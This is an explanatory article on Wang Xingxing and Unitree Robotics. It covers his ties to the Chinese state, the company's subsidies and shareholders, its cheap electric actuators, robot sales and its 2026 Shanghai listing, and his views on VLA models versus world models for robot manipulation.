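# Wang Xingxing, Unitree Robotics and China's push for embodied AI

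## Wang Xingxing, his company and the Chinese state

Wang Xingxing (王兴兴, born in 1990) is a Chinese engineer who founded the robot maker Unitree Robotics (宇树科技) in the eastern city of Hangzhou in 2016. He is still its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, over a quarter of the world market according to *The Robots Cometh*, a profile in *Time* magazine (Campbell, 2026). It listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in August 2026. Zheng (2026) reported in *宇树科技8月7日网上路演 定价与估值受关注* that Wang controlled 34.76% of the shares before the listing but 68.78% of the votes, because his own shares carry extra votes, and that he would hold at most 65.31% of the votes afterwards.

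Unitree's field is embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. An embodied system takes in camera images and readings from its own joints and produces movements, whereas a chatbot takes in and produces text. Chinese policy documents use the term "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), and Wang sometimes says "physical AI". Unitree mainly sells quadrupeds, four-legged robots that most people call robot dogs, and humanoids, which have a roughly human form, usually with two legs and two arms. Quadrupeds matured first, partly because people don't expect them to pick things up.

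The Chinese government wants to lead in embodied AI, and *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026), a Reuters explainer in The Standard, describes Unitree as a symbol of that drive. It is harder to establish whether the state made the company what it is or became involved once it was already succeeding. The answer affects how one interprets both Unitree's success and the American case against it.

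### From a 200-yuan biped to Unitree

Wang grew up in Ningbo, on the coast of Zhejiang province, and began studying mechatronics (the combination of mechanics, electronics and control) at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in 2009. In his first year he built a small two-legged robot that could walk a few steps, on a budget of 200 yuan (about $30). According to The Star's *Meet Wang Xingxing, the young Chinese robotics star from Unitree*, a poor English exam score later kept him out of a top-tier university for his master's degree, so he went to Shanghai University.

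There he built XDog, a quadruped prototype, for around 20,000 yuan in 2015. He drove its legs with electric motors, while the American company Boston Dynamics was using hydraulics, and the robot won him 80,000 yuan in a local competition. XDog's originality is disputed. The Chinese interviewer in ChinaTalk's translated *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* credits Wang with designing the hardware and control algorithms independently. An anonymous roboticist who annotated the translation says that much of the design came from work already published by Sangbae Kim at MIT and Dan Koditschek at the University of Pennsylvania, and that Unitree's real achievement was to turn such research into cheap, reliable products with the help of Chinese suppliers. The annotator works in the industry and offers no part-by-part comparison, but the claim fits Unitree's later reputation for low prices.

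After graduating in 2016, Wang took a job at the drone maker DJI but left within months. XDog had attracted press coverage in China and abroad, an angel investor offered him 2 million yuan, and he founded Unitree that August, aged 26. Wang has recalled that in its early years the company sometimes struggled to meet its payroll, and an admiring commentary on a Zhengzhou government website notes that for a long time it could not raise money for its robot dogs. Wang had no interest in humanoids at the time and once told an investor that Unitree would never make one. He changed his mind when AI methods made such complicated machines easier to control, and Unitree released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023.

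### The symposium of 17 February 2025

Most people outside robotics first heard of Wang because of where he sat at a meeting on 17 February 2025, when Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, met private business leaders in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. (Some online encyclopedia entries wrongly date the meeting to January.) It was the first such gathering since November 2018, according to Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector's Role in Rare Meeting With Business Titans* (2025), and it followed several years in which regulators had been hard on private companies. Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang attended, and Wang Huning, the Party's chief ideologue, presided.

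The Japanese research institute RIETI counted 31 entrepreneurs among the guests. No property developers attended. Six of the companies were from Zhejiang, five of them from Hangzhou. Wang Xingxing, the only guest born in the 1990s, sat in the front row with Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL, Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Unitree was tiny compared with their companies, with 2024 revenue of 393 million yuan (about $54 million), according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

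Wang also spoke, which is probably more telling than where he sat. Only six guests did, according to a Fortune (2025) report citing the state news agency Xinhua: Ren, Wang Chuanfu, Lei, the agricultural magnate Liu Yonghao, the chip designer Yu Renrong and Wang Xingxing. Jack Ma and Pony Ma attended but did not speak. The official account from China's State Council gives no details of what Wang told Xi. It covers all six speeches in one sentence, which states that the speakers gave opinions and advice on developing the private sector. Even the guest list had to be pieced together partly from television footage; a wire report in Shepparton News relied on video from the state broadcaster CCTV and on an unnamed source. Wang's publicly reported remarks came afterwards and did not address policy. He told CCTV that AI-driven robots were improving faster than he had expected and that humanoids would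 reach "a whole new level" by the end of the year.

RIETI took Wang's presence as a sign that the government would actively support young entrepreneurs and next-generation technology. Zhang Jun, chief economist at China Galaxy Securities, told China Daily that some of the invited firms had little revenue but strong growth potential, and that inviting them showed a determination to cultivate future industries. Shares in a maker of sliding bearings that investors regarded as a Unitree supplier rose 62% in five trading days. US lawmakers have since cited Wang's appearance as evidence of his ties to the state.

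The best-known reading of the seating plan was about Jack Ma. The China analyst Bill Bishop, quoted in UTS's *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?*, concluded from Ma's front-row place and his handshake with Xi that the leadership had rehabilitated him. Bishop had a basis for this inference, since Ma had kept a low profile after officials stopped the flotation of his company Ant Group in 2020. Wang Xingxing had never been out of favour, so his seat cannot be read as a sign of rehabilitation. In *Xi's Hard Tech Avengers*, the analyst Ray Wang and his co-author Ottinger were more sceptical about the meeting. They pointed out that concrete policy had yet to emerge, and explained the presence of the Party's propaganda chief by saying that such meetings are more about messaging than substance.

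The sceptics seem to have the stronger case. Wang's front-row seat and speaking slot show that the leadership wanted robotics represented, but not that the state directs Unitree. A government that directed the company would have seated him there, but so would one that only wanted to be associated with a popular young firm whose robots had danced on national television three weeks earlier. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other evidence, mainly financial.

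### Plans, shares and subsidies

China had a national policy on humanoids before the symposium. ChinaTalk's editors summarise the government's stated goals as mass production by 2025 and world leadership by 2027. In March 2025, a little over two weeks after the symposium, Li Qiang's annual government work report named embodied intelligence among the industries of the future that the state would foster. The Party's proposals that October for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also named it. Wang said in April 2024 that official interest began when Tesla started work on a humanoid, because governments and institutions wanted to get in early rather than wait for Elon Musk to succeed and then try to catch up.

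Such documents favour an industry and do not mention Unitree. The state support that reached the company can be traced through its share register and accounts, both disclosed in its listing prospectus. On the narrowest definition, the state owned 0.67% of the company before the flotation, the share that the prospectus marks as directly state-owned. Funds without that mark also hold public money, and the fuller list below includes them.

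| Shareholder | Stake before listing | Public body behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Robotics Industry Development Fund | 3.83% | City of Beijing |
| Four vehicles tied to Shenzhen Capital Group (including the 0.67%) | 2.55% | City of Shenzhen |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 2.11% | Central government |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | 0.93% | A Beijing district |
| China Mobile's venture fund | 0.60% | State-owned telecoms company |

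These stakes total about 10%. Adding two vehicles of CITIC Securities, a brokerage whose largest shareholder is a state conglomerate, would bring the total to roughly 14.5%. A 2025 ownership chart by The Wire China also traces holdings to the national social security fund. The Chinese state therefore owns part of Unitree, though its direct stake is under 1%. Wang has a majority of the votes.

The timing and price of these investments matter more than the total. The Beijing robotics fund registered only in January 2024, more than seven years after Wang started the company, so it cannot have supported Unitree through the years when it was short of money. In the June 2025 funding round, investors put in 694 million yuan, of which the state-linked holders in the table supplied about 150 million. China Mobile's fund paid 80 million, and Tencent paid the same amount for the same number of shares.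 The public funds were therefore investing at the market price, which helped Unitree much less than a gift would have, though a willing investor with public money is still useful to a young company.

The Beijing fund also has a seat on the board. Its nominee, Liang Wangnan, spent much of his career managing state assets for the city, and he is also a director of Galbot, a Beijing company that makes competing robots. This looks more like a city spreading its investments across an industry than a state steering one favoured company, although the seat does give Beijing's officials a way to learn what the board is discussing.

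Subsidies are the part of the record where accusation and accounts lie furthest apart. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, has accused Unitree of benefiting from "generous state subsidies", as Campbell reported. The prospectus gives these amounts:

| Period | Government subsidies (million yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5 | 2.0% |
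| 2023 | 6.6 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | 9.8 | 2.5% |
| January–September 2025 | 12.7 | 1.1% |

The subsidies total under 32 million yuan, or about $4.4 million, over almost four years. The company says the 2025 subsidies equalled 7.44% of its pre-tax profit and denies depending on them significantly. The percentage probably overstates its dependence, because a large one-off award of shares to staff reduced that profit. Without that charge, the subsidies would have been about 2.5% of profit.

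The subsidy figure leaves out the tax incentives that the prospectus says the company enjoys. It also leaves out any public money that reaches Unitree through sales. The Reuters explainer says that most current demand for humanoids comes from universities and from government-backed projects in education, research and demonstration. If public bodies pay for a large part of the robots, this form of support could easily be bigger than the others put together. It is also the hardest to measure, since a Chinese university that buys a robot dog for its laboratory may be doing so for the same reasons as an American one.

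### Hangzhou and the Gala

Unitree has closer ties to local government than to Beijing. The Chinese press calls Unitree and five other young Hangzhou firms the city's "six little dragons". The others are the AI company DeepSeek, the games studio Game Science, the robot maker Deep Robotics, the brain-interface company BrainCo and the design-software company Manycore. The nickname caught on in early 2025, and the six made their first joint appearance that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Li (2025) reported. The nickname brings no funding. Unitree has a firmer link to local government through a pilot-testing centre that opened as a company in May 2025. Unitree holds 10% of it, and two local state-owned groups hold 86%.

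State television has also supported Unitree by giving it publicity. CCTV chooses who appears in its Spring Festival Gala, which it broadcasts on the eve of the Lunar New Year to an audience in the hundreds of millions. Unitree's quadrupeds performed in 2021, dressed as cattle for the Year of the Ox. Its H1 humanoids danced a northern folk dance in January 2025, and the company returned in 2026, as Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026) noted. Between those two appearances, the State Council's press office presented Wang to Chinese and foreign reporters at an event for model entrepreneurs, according to Zhitong Finance's *A number of private entrepreneurs including Yushu Wang Xingxing* (2025). None of this would be recorded as state aid, but for a company with a small advertising budget it may have been worth more than all the subsidies in the prospectus.

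### Wang's own account

Wang has said little about what the government did for him, and he said most of it to the Party's own newspaper, where he was unlikely to complain. When a reporter asked what support the robot industry needed, he answered that "the government already provides us with strong support" but did not list any of it (Dou, *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing to People's Daily*). He asked for a more open attitude to new products and for confidence that would last through the next downturn in the industry's popularity. He praised Zhejiang for an open and inclusive business environment, but explained the success of its technology firms by saying that cities do well when they attract young people. He had expected the 2025 Gala to have about the same effect as the one in 2021, and called the result "completely unexpected". The attention helped sales across the industry in the first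 half of 2025, but left him less time for engineering.

Wang has been more forthcoming about what this kind of help cannot do. He told the same reporter that the main obstacle to putting humanoids into homes and factories was that the AI inside them was not good enough, in China or anywhere else. Money alone would not fix that. In the April 2024 interview, before Xi's symposium and most of the attention, he said the industry had no shortage of funds and that companies barely a year old were already worth a billion yuan. He thought that until the technology and the business model were proven, a company with too much money would not know how to spend it and could easily waste it.

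## The robots, their buyers and the stock market listing

Unitree had little money to spare in its first years and built its business on low prices. Its Go1 robot dog went on sale in 2021 at 16,000 yuan, and its successor cost less than 10,000. A university laboratory could buy one from an ordinary equipment budget.

### How Unitree made legged robots cheap

Every joint of a walking robot needs a strong, fast and light drive. Boston Dynamics long used hydraulics, in which a pump forces oil through hoses and valves and the pressure moves the leg. Hydraulic drives are very strong for their size, but the pumps and precision valves are expensive, and the system is noisy and can leak.

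In XDog, Wang used electric outer-rotor motors instead. The magnets in these motors sit on a shell that spins around the fixed coils, whereas the moving part of an ordinary motor spins inside them. The magnetic force therefore acts further from the axis, and the motor produces more torque (turning force) for its weight. Such motors were cheap because drones had already created a mass market for them. Unitree has used electric drive in its quadrupeds since its first commercial product, the Laikago of 2017.

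A motor with more torque needs less gearing. A weak, fast motor has to turn many times for each turn of the joint, and the high-ratio gearbox this requires tends to be expensive. It also tends to break when a foot hits the ground hard, because the shock cannot easily push the motor backwards. With a low ratio, the shock passes through the gears to the motor, and the control software can estimate the force at the foot from the motor's current, often without a separate force sensor. Unitree uses planetary gearboxes, in which several small gears circle a central one and share the load.

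Unitree then packs the motor, gearbox, drive electronics, position sensors and cooling into one sealed housing to make an actuator, the complete unit that moves one joint. According to the prospectus, the actuator works at −20 to 55 °C and has a quick-release fitting for replacement. Unitree also designs its own robot hands, battery management and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It therefore pays no outside supplier's margin on these parts, and its engineers can design a motor to suit a leg instead of designing the leg around the motor.

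"Made in-house" is only partly true, however. Unitree designs the core parts and assembles them on its own premises, mostly with contract labour. It buys most machined pieces from outside firms and pays others to mount circuit boards, mould plastic and wind motor coils. At the end of 2025 it had 516 employees, of whom 123 worked in production. It owned no buildings, and its machinery had cost only 13 million yuan. Yet it sold more than 28,000 robots that year. A company can work like this only if it has many capable suppliers, so the low prices are due in large part to Chinese manufacturing in general.

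Finally, Unitree reuses joints, batteries, structural parts and software from one model to the next, including from quadrupeds to humanoids. This spreads the cost of each design over more machines and lets the company order parts in larger quantities. It spent only 50 million yuan on research and development in 2023, the year it launched two quadrupeds and its first humanoid.

Unitree's accounts suggest that it cut its costs and did not simply sell at a loss. Between 2023 and 2025 the average price of its quadrupeds fell from 38,300 to 30,300 yuan, and that of its humanoids from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan. Over the same period its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, rose from 44% to 60%. Most of the fall in humanoid prices is probably due to a switch to smaller models, but that would not explain why the company's overall margin rose.

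### The main models

The prices below come from the prospectus, which gives none for the models marked with a dash.

| Model | Launch | Price (yuan) | Type and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 2021 | 16,000 | Small quadruped for consumers, teaching and research |
| Go2 | 2023 | From 9,997 | Successor to the Go1, with voice control |
| B2 | 2023 | – | Industrial quadruped for inspection and rescue; walks with a load of over 40 kg |
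| H1 | August 2023 | About 593,000 (average of the first five sold) | Full-size humanoid for research and performance |
| G1 | May 2024 | From 85,000 | Humanoid 132 cm tall, for research, teaching and shows |
| R1 | July 2025 | From 29,900 | Light humanoid (25 kg) for consumers, developers and schools |
| H2 | October 2025 | – | Full-size humanoid for testing AI models and trying out jobs |
| GD01 | By May 2026 | – | 420 kg machine that switches between two and four legs, for research and civilian transport |

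Most customers pay more than the starting prices. The basic versions of the G1 and R1 can only run set routines such as walking and dancing, and a buyer who wants to program the robot needs a more expensive edition. This is probably the main reason the average humanoid sold in 2025 cost almost twice the G1's starting price, even though Unitree says the G1 was the best-selling humanoid in the world.

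Unitree's speeds and "firsts" are company claims, from a list of records it compiled itself using public information. The company credits the H1 with the first standing backflip by a full-size electric humanoid, in March 2024, and with running speeds that rose from 3.3 metres per second that year to 10 in 2026. The records also describe best runs, which can exceed the specified top speed of the product on sale. The Go1's "world record" is 4.7 metres per second, but its specification gives about 3.7.

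Races are better evidence. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, an H1 won the 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 34 seconds, averaging 3.8 metres per second, a pace many amateur runners could match. Days before its listing, Unitree presented a humanoid called "Superman" that it said could run at 12.66 metres per second and jump 2 metres from a standing start. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) noted that Unitree had published no detailed test protocol and that the figures did not mean the robot was in commercial production.

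### Who buys the robots

Unitree now earns more from humanoids than from quadrupeds, though it still sells far more quadrupeds. In 2023 it sold 3,121 quadrupeds and five humanoids. In 2025 it sold 23,037 quadrupeds for 698 million yuan and 5,215 humanoids for 868 million. Humanoids made up 18% of the robots sold that year and 52% of product revenue, up from 2% of revenue in 2023. Components such as hands and lidar brought in another 6%.

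Unitree's humanoids go mainly to research and education customers, such as universities and schools, which brought in 73.6% of humanoid revenue between January and September 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Commercial uses such as shopping malls and exhibitions made up 17.4%, and industry only 9%. Unitree's quadrupeds have got further into industrial work. The company names State Grid, Sinopec, the steelmaker Baowu, Amazon and BASF among the firms that have tried its robots, mostly without saying how many each bought or for what.

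Unitree doesn't rely heavily on any single customer. Its five largest accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. The largest, a European buyer not named in the prospectus, accounted for 3%, and the online retailer JD.com came second. Distributors handled 38% of product sales, which makes it harder to know who ends up using the machines.

Researchers are a limited market, since a laboratory that has bought a few robots may not need more for years. Analysts at the bank HSBC wrote in July 2026 that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary" and would probably not last beyond a year or two unless the robots' AI improved significantly (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*). Unitree warns investors that demand from robot rental businesses may cool, which could lead to price cuts across the industry.

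Customers outside China provided 44% of product revenue in 2025, or 732 million yuan, down from 56% in 2024. Overseas sales more than tripled in 2025, but sales in China grew even faster. Gordon reported that the United States alone accounted for 18% of revenue, which leaves roughly a quarter for other countries outside China. The US restrictions of July 2026 put the American share most at risk.

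### Three figures for one market share

Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025. It counts only 5,215 as sold, because some customers had not formally accepted their machines by the end of the year. Published market shares differ mainly because nobody knows how many humanoids were shipped worldwide.

The most common figure for Unitree's share is 32.4%, which implies a world total of about 17,000. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) attributes the figure to the prospectus, while Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges nearly 630% on Shanghai market debut* (2026) attributes it to a market research report. The Associated Press puts the world total at about 15,000, which would give Unitree about 37%. *Time*'s "over a quarter" is consistent with both percentages and may be cautious wording.

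The totals vary because many robot makers are private and publish no audited numbers, and because definitions of a humanoid differ. The estimates of about 150 humanoids each for the American companies Figure and Agility Robotics, for example, are unconfirmed. Unitree leaves out robots that have two arms but move on wheels. An analyst who includes them will get a bigger market and may give Unitree a smaller share of it.

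Unitree's share of the quadruped market is even less certain. Xinhua puts it at nearly 60%. But the research firm IDC estimated worldwide sales at about 20,000 quadrupeds in 2024, which would make Unitree's share about 36%, based on its sales of 7,136 that year. Xinhua's figure may refer to 2025, when Unitree's sales tripled, or to a narrower class of robot.

Unitree's lead in humanoids may also have been brief. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) cites reports by IDC and Smart Analytics Global showing that AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026.

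### From private company to stock market

In May 2025 Unitree prepared for its listing by converting itself into a joint-stock company, the legal form that a Chinese listing requires, and creating the special shares that give Wang a majority of the votes. In June the funding round valued the company at 12.7 billion yuan, including the money raised.

On 20 March 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application to raise 4.2 billion yuan on the STAR Market, its board for technology companies. The exchange's listing committee approved it on 1 June, after 73 days, which China Daily described as a record pace. That figure slightly understates how long the process took, because Unitree had gone through a preliminary review before the public filing. The securities regulator gave its consent on 2 July.

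Unitree offered 40.45 million new shares, a tenth of its total after the offering. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* reported that Chinese investment banks had widely expected a valuation above 40 billion yuan, or roughly 104 yuan a share. Strong demand from institutions pushed the final price to 150.80 yuan, and the company raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million), 1.9 billion more than it had sought. It had planned to spend nearly half of the original 4.2 billion on AI models and 624 million on a factory.

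Some of the shares went to selected long-term investors. DeepSeek, another of Hangzhou's "little dragons", paid 141 million yuan and agreed not to sell for three years, according to the placement list in China Securities Journal (2026). Its stake of about 0.2% looks more like a sign of planned cooperation than a source of influence. Investment arms of the oil group CNPC and China Southern Power Grid, both of which have tried out Unitree's robots, paid 136 million yuan each.

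Trading began on 19 August. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the offer price, and closed at 845. Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) called the rise the largest first-day gain of the year so far. With 404.5 million shares, the company was worth about 445 billion yuan at the opening price and 342 billion at the close, compared with 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan.

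| Date | Share price (yuan) | Company value (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, August 2026 | 150.80 | 61 | 36 |
| Opening, 19 August | 1,100 | 445 | 262 |
| Close, 19 August | 845 | 342 | 201 |
| Low, 15 October | 404.03 | 163 | 96 |
| Close, 23 November | 708 | 286 | 169 |

Unitree was worth about $50 billion at the close of its first day of trading, more than the $39 billion at which investors had valued Figure in September 2025. Many news reports valued Unitree at $66 billion after that first day, but that number matches the opening price.

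The size of the jump had less to do with Unitree itself than it might seem. Mainland regulators try to keep offer prices low to protect small investors, as Gordon explained, and large first-day gains are common for popular Chinese listings. The memory-chip maker CXMT had risen 460% on its first day three weeks earlier. Unitree had also sold only a tenth of its shares, so a fairly small number of trades set the price for the whole company. Still, even the offer price valued Unitree at 219 times its previous year's net profit.

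### Profits and the third quarter of 2026

Published figures for Unitree's profit in 2025 and 2026 differ widely. Most are correct but cover different periods and treat one-off items differently.

| Period | Net profit (million yuan) | Net profit without one-off items (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 278 | 591 |
| January–March 2026 | 50 (down 48%) | 40 (down 53%) |
| January–September 2026 | 387 (up 271%) | 349 (down 19%) |

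The main one-off item dates from June 2025, when the partnership that holds shares for Unitree's staff bought new ones at their nominal value. Accounting rules treat such a discount as a cost, in this case 349 million yuan, although no cash left the company. This lowered net profit for 2025 and so exaggerated growth in 2026. (By coincidence, profit without one-off items in the first nine months of 2026 was also 349 million yuan.) The second column, which shows a decline, is the better guide to the business.

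Some smaller discrepancies come from revisions to the prospectus. The March draft put 2025 revenue at 1.71 billion yuan, which EHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics files for IPO on Shanghai stock market* (2026) repeats, and net profit at 288 million. The May version puts them at 1.70 billion and 278 million. One news report also gave third-quarter profit as 387 million yuan, but that is the total for nine months.

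In the third quarter, revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, while net profit fell 17% to 113 million. Research and development spending rose 250% to 127 million yuan, or 19% of revenue, mostly because of AI models, computing power and new staff. Selling costs also tripled over the first nine months, to 230 million yuan. Part of that paid for promotion around the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, so publicity from state television cost more than it had before. The gross margin fell by nearly six percentage points, and Gasgoo estimated that this cost the company about 100 million yuan.

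Inventory reached 1.02 billion yuan at the end of September, almost three times its level at the start of the year. Gasgoo took this as a sign that Unitree was stocking up on components for coming orders, but it could also mean that the company has made more robots than it can quickly sell.

The rise in research spending makes Unitree's unusual profitability in earlier years look less impressive, because it came partly from putting off the expensive work on AI. In 2025 the company spent only 8.5% of its revenue on research, and it acknowledged in the prospectus that some competitors spent more. Had it spent 19%, its costs would have been about 180 million yuan higher, though it would still have made money. UBTech, a larger rival, lost 715 million yuan that year on revenue of 2 billion.

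Unitree's shares fell to less than half their first-day close by mid-October and then recovered. On 23 November they rose by the daily limit of 20% to 708 yuan, after the government published a plan to encourage the use of robots in elderly care and regulators took steps to support the stock market. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026), thought the rise in robot shares was partly short-term speculation.

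Three days later Wang told a business conference in Beijing that profitability was important but not the only way to judge a robot company. He said Unitree would "definitely increase investment" in promising technologies such as AI, even if profits fell. Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn't Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026) also reported his forecast that China would make more robots than cars within five to ten years. The remark about profit was convenient a month after a weak quarterly report, but it also fairly described what Unitree had told investors it would do with their money. With 7.4 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, the company can afford several years of heavy research. Whether that spending pays off depends on the AI becoming good enough for Unitree to sell humanoids to buyers other than researchers.

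## Wang's views on what robot AI can and cannot do

A Unitree humanoid can do a backflip but cannot reliably tidy a room it has not seen before, even though people find tidying much easier than backflips. This is because developers have a good method for teaching robots to move, but no equally good one for teaching manipulation, the handling of objects.

### How robots learn to move

Engineers used to write equations by hand for each movement, and often had to start again when the surroundings changed. Unitree now relies on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Most of the trials take place in simulation, where a virtual copy of the robot starts by moving its joints more or less at random. It earns points for staying upright or keeping to a requested speed, and loses points for falling. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm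 adjusts the controller (the neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands) to increase its expected total reward. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without damaging real ones. Wang said in April 2024 that AI had cut the time needed to teach a humanoid to walk from a year or two to one month, according to ChinaTalk.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot whose controller works in simulation may fall over on a real floor. One remedy is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and weight during simulated training. A controller that copes with all the variations is more likely to cope with the real world too. *BFM-Zero* (Li et al., 2026) used this method to train a whole-body controller for a humanoid.

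A backflip suits this method well because Unitree knows the robot's weight and shape, the floor is flat, and the robot needs little information about the room. A program can also easily check whether the robot landed on its feet.

### Why handling objects is harder

A robot picking up a cup has to grip it firmly enough to hold it without crushing it, whether the cup is glass or paper, full or empty. Simulators reproduce this kind of contact poorly, and it is hard to write a scoring rule for a tidy room. Developers therefore rely heavily on demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely and the model learns to imitate the recorded movements. This data is scarce. An hour of remote control yields less than an hour of usable data, as Phoenix's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026) explains, because many attempts fail and staff have to clean and label the rest.

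Wang emphasises a different problem, which is that a robot's errors build up each time it senses and moves. In a speech at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, he compared robots with language models, which lose almost no information because they take in and produce digital text. A robot's sensors don't measure the world exactly, and its motors don't carry out commands exactly. The camera may show the hand about to close on an object, but the hand still misses by a few millimetres. Long tasks are harder still, because a robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time will complete the whole task only about 60% of the time.

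Wang said that, with enough data from one fixed setting, a model can succeed nearly 100% of the time, but that its success rate drops sharply if the objects or surroundings change a little (高, 2026, *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*). In October he said that AI had basically solved planning and navigation for robots, but that manipulation still lacked precision and reliability.

### The dispute over VLA models

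Wang has long thought that software holds robots back more than hardware does. Without the right software, he said in 2024, even advanced hardware was "just an expensive pile of metal". At the August 2025 World Robot Conference, he argued that the industry focused too much on collecting data and needed better-designed models. He mainly criticized vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics* reported that most of the industry used such models and that he called them "relatively dumb".

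Wang objected to VLA models partly because he thought they needed more good data than companies could collect. He thought a better design might need only a small amount. He favoured world models, which predict what will happen next, including the effects of the robot's own actions.

Suppose someone asks a robot to pick up a cup that stands next to a bottle. A VLA model would typically handle the request like this:

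1. It takes in the camera image, the instruction and the current positions of the joints.
2. A component that developers trained earlier on pictures and text matches the word "cup" to the right part of the image.
3. The model outputs a short sequence of arm and hand movements, resembling those in its demonstrations.
4. The robot carries out some of them, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

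The robot will avoid the bottle only if its training happened to teach it suitable movements, because the model never predicts what the arm will do to the bottle. *Genie Envisioner*, a 2025 paper, argues more generally that VLA models cannot simulate possible outcomes without a world model.

A system built around a world model adds a prediction:

1. It takes in the same image and instruction.
2. It predicts how the scene will change, for example by generating a short video of the hand lifting the cup.
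3. It works out which joint movements would produce that change. Some systems instead consider several movements, predict the result of each, and choose one that leaves the bottle standing.
4. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

Wang acknowledged that generating video takes a lot of computing power. A video can also look right but be physically wrong, for instance if the hand lifts a full cup as though it weighed nothing.

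*LDA-1B* (2026) expresses these differences as probabilities. If o is what the robot observes now, o′ is what it will observe later and a is its actions, a VLA model learns p(a | o), the probability of each action given the present observation (and the instruction). A world model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of each later observation given the present one and the action. Working out the movements from a predicted picture requires p(a | o, o′). World-action models, which became popular in 2026, learn to predict the future and the actions together.

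World models can also learn from video that has no record of a robot's joint movements, and such video is much easier to find. *OpenWAM*, a world-action model, was pretrained on 14,640 hours of video without action labels. Unitree's latest model used about 2,500 hours of robot data.

Chen Jianyu, the founder of the robot maker Robotera, defended VLA models at the same 2025 conference. In Huanqiu's *对话星动纪元陈建宇* (2025), he said that the term covers any robot that sees, understands language and acts, and that world models are a development within it. By that definition, Wang's alternative is also a VLA model, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. Chen argued more convincingly from practical results, saying that his robots had already reached more than 70% of human efficiency in some factory uses and that he expected 90% the following year, though he was describing his own company's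 products.

Opinion has since moved towards Wang. In April 2026 Jim Fan, who leads a robotics laboratory at Nvidia, declared VLA models obsolete and world-action models their successor, according to KOCPC's *The Endgame in Robotics Research* (2026). Test results are less decisive. *UniVEP* (2026) lists the success rates of a VLA model (StarVLA) and a world-action model (FastWAM) on 42 manipulation tasks. StarVLA did better on 21 tasks and FastWAM on 19, with two ties. FastWAM was better at placing an empty cup (94% against 80%) and StarVLA at putting bottles in a dustbin (36% against 4%). FastWAM's average was higher, at 59% against 55%, but StarVLA failed completely at pressing an alarm clock and a bell, and without those two tasks it was ahead by one point.

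Other experiments suggest that Wang underrated data. *LEGS* (2026) trained three VLA models for humanoids on different sets of demonstrations, without changing the models' designs. On the hardest task, each model failed all ten attempts after training on 50 remote-control demonstrations. After training on 50 synthetic demonstrations, they succeeded one, three and five times out of ten, and with 200 they succeeded two, five and six times. The robot improved at picking up and putting down objects, while its walking hardly differed, which supports Wang's view that the difficulty lies in handling objects.

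Even good humanoid models still fail often. In October 2026, *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* reported success in 25 of 40 attempts (62.5%) at four real-world tasks, compared with 40% for the strongest rival. The model scored 90% on a separate set of simulated tasks. Its developers had pretrained it on recordings of people. Wang was right that the VLA models of 2025 were not good enough, but better data has helped them more than his argument implied.

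### Unitree's own models

Unitree has worked on both approaches, in a family of models called UnifoLM.

| Model | Released | Type | Robot data | Results reported by Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 | September 2025 | World model with an action component | Open-X collection and five Unitree datasets | Sample videos |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | January 2026 | VLA | About 340 hours | 98.7% on the LIBERO simulation benchmark; 12 types of task on a G1 |
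| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | September 2026 | Combination of the two | About 2,500 hours | 64 tasks on a G1 |

Unitree built a world model by adapting a video generator to robot scenes. According to Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), the model can either help a robot choose its actions or serve as a simulator that produces training data. The project page compares predicted videos with real ones but gives no success rates.

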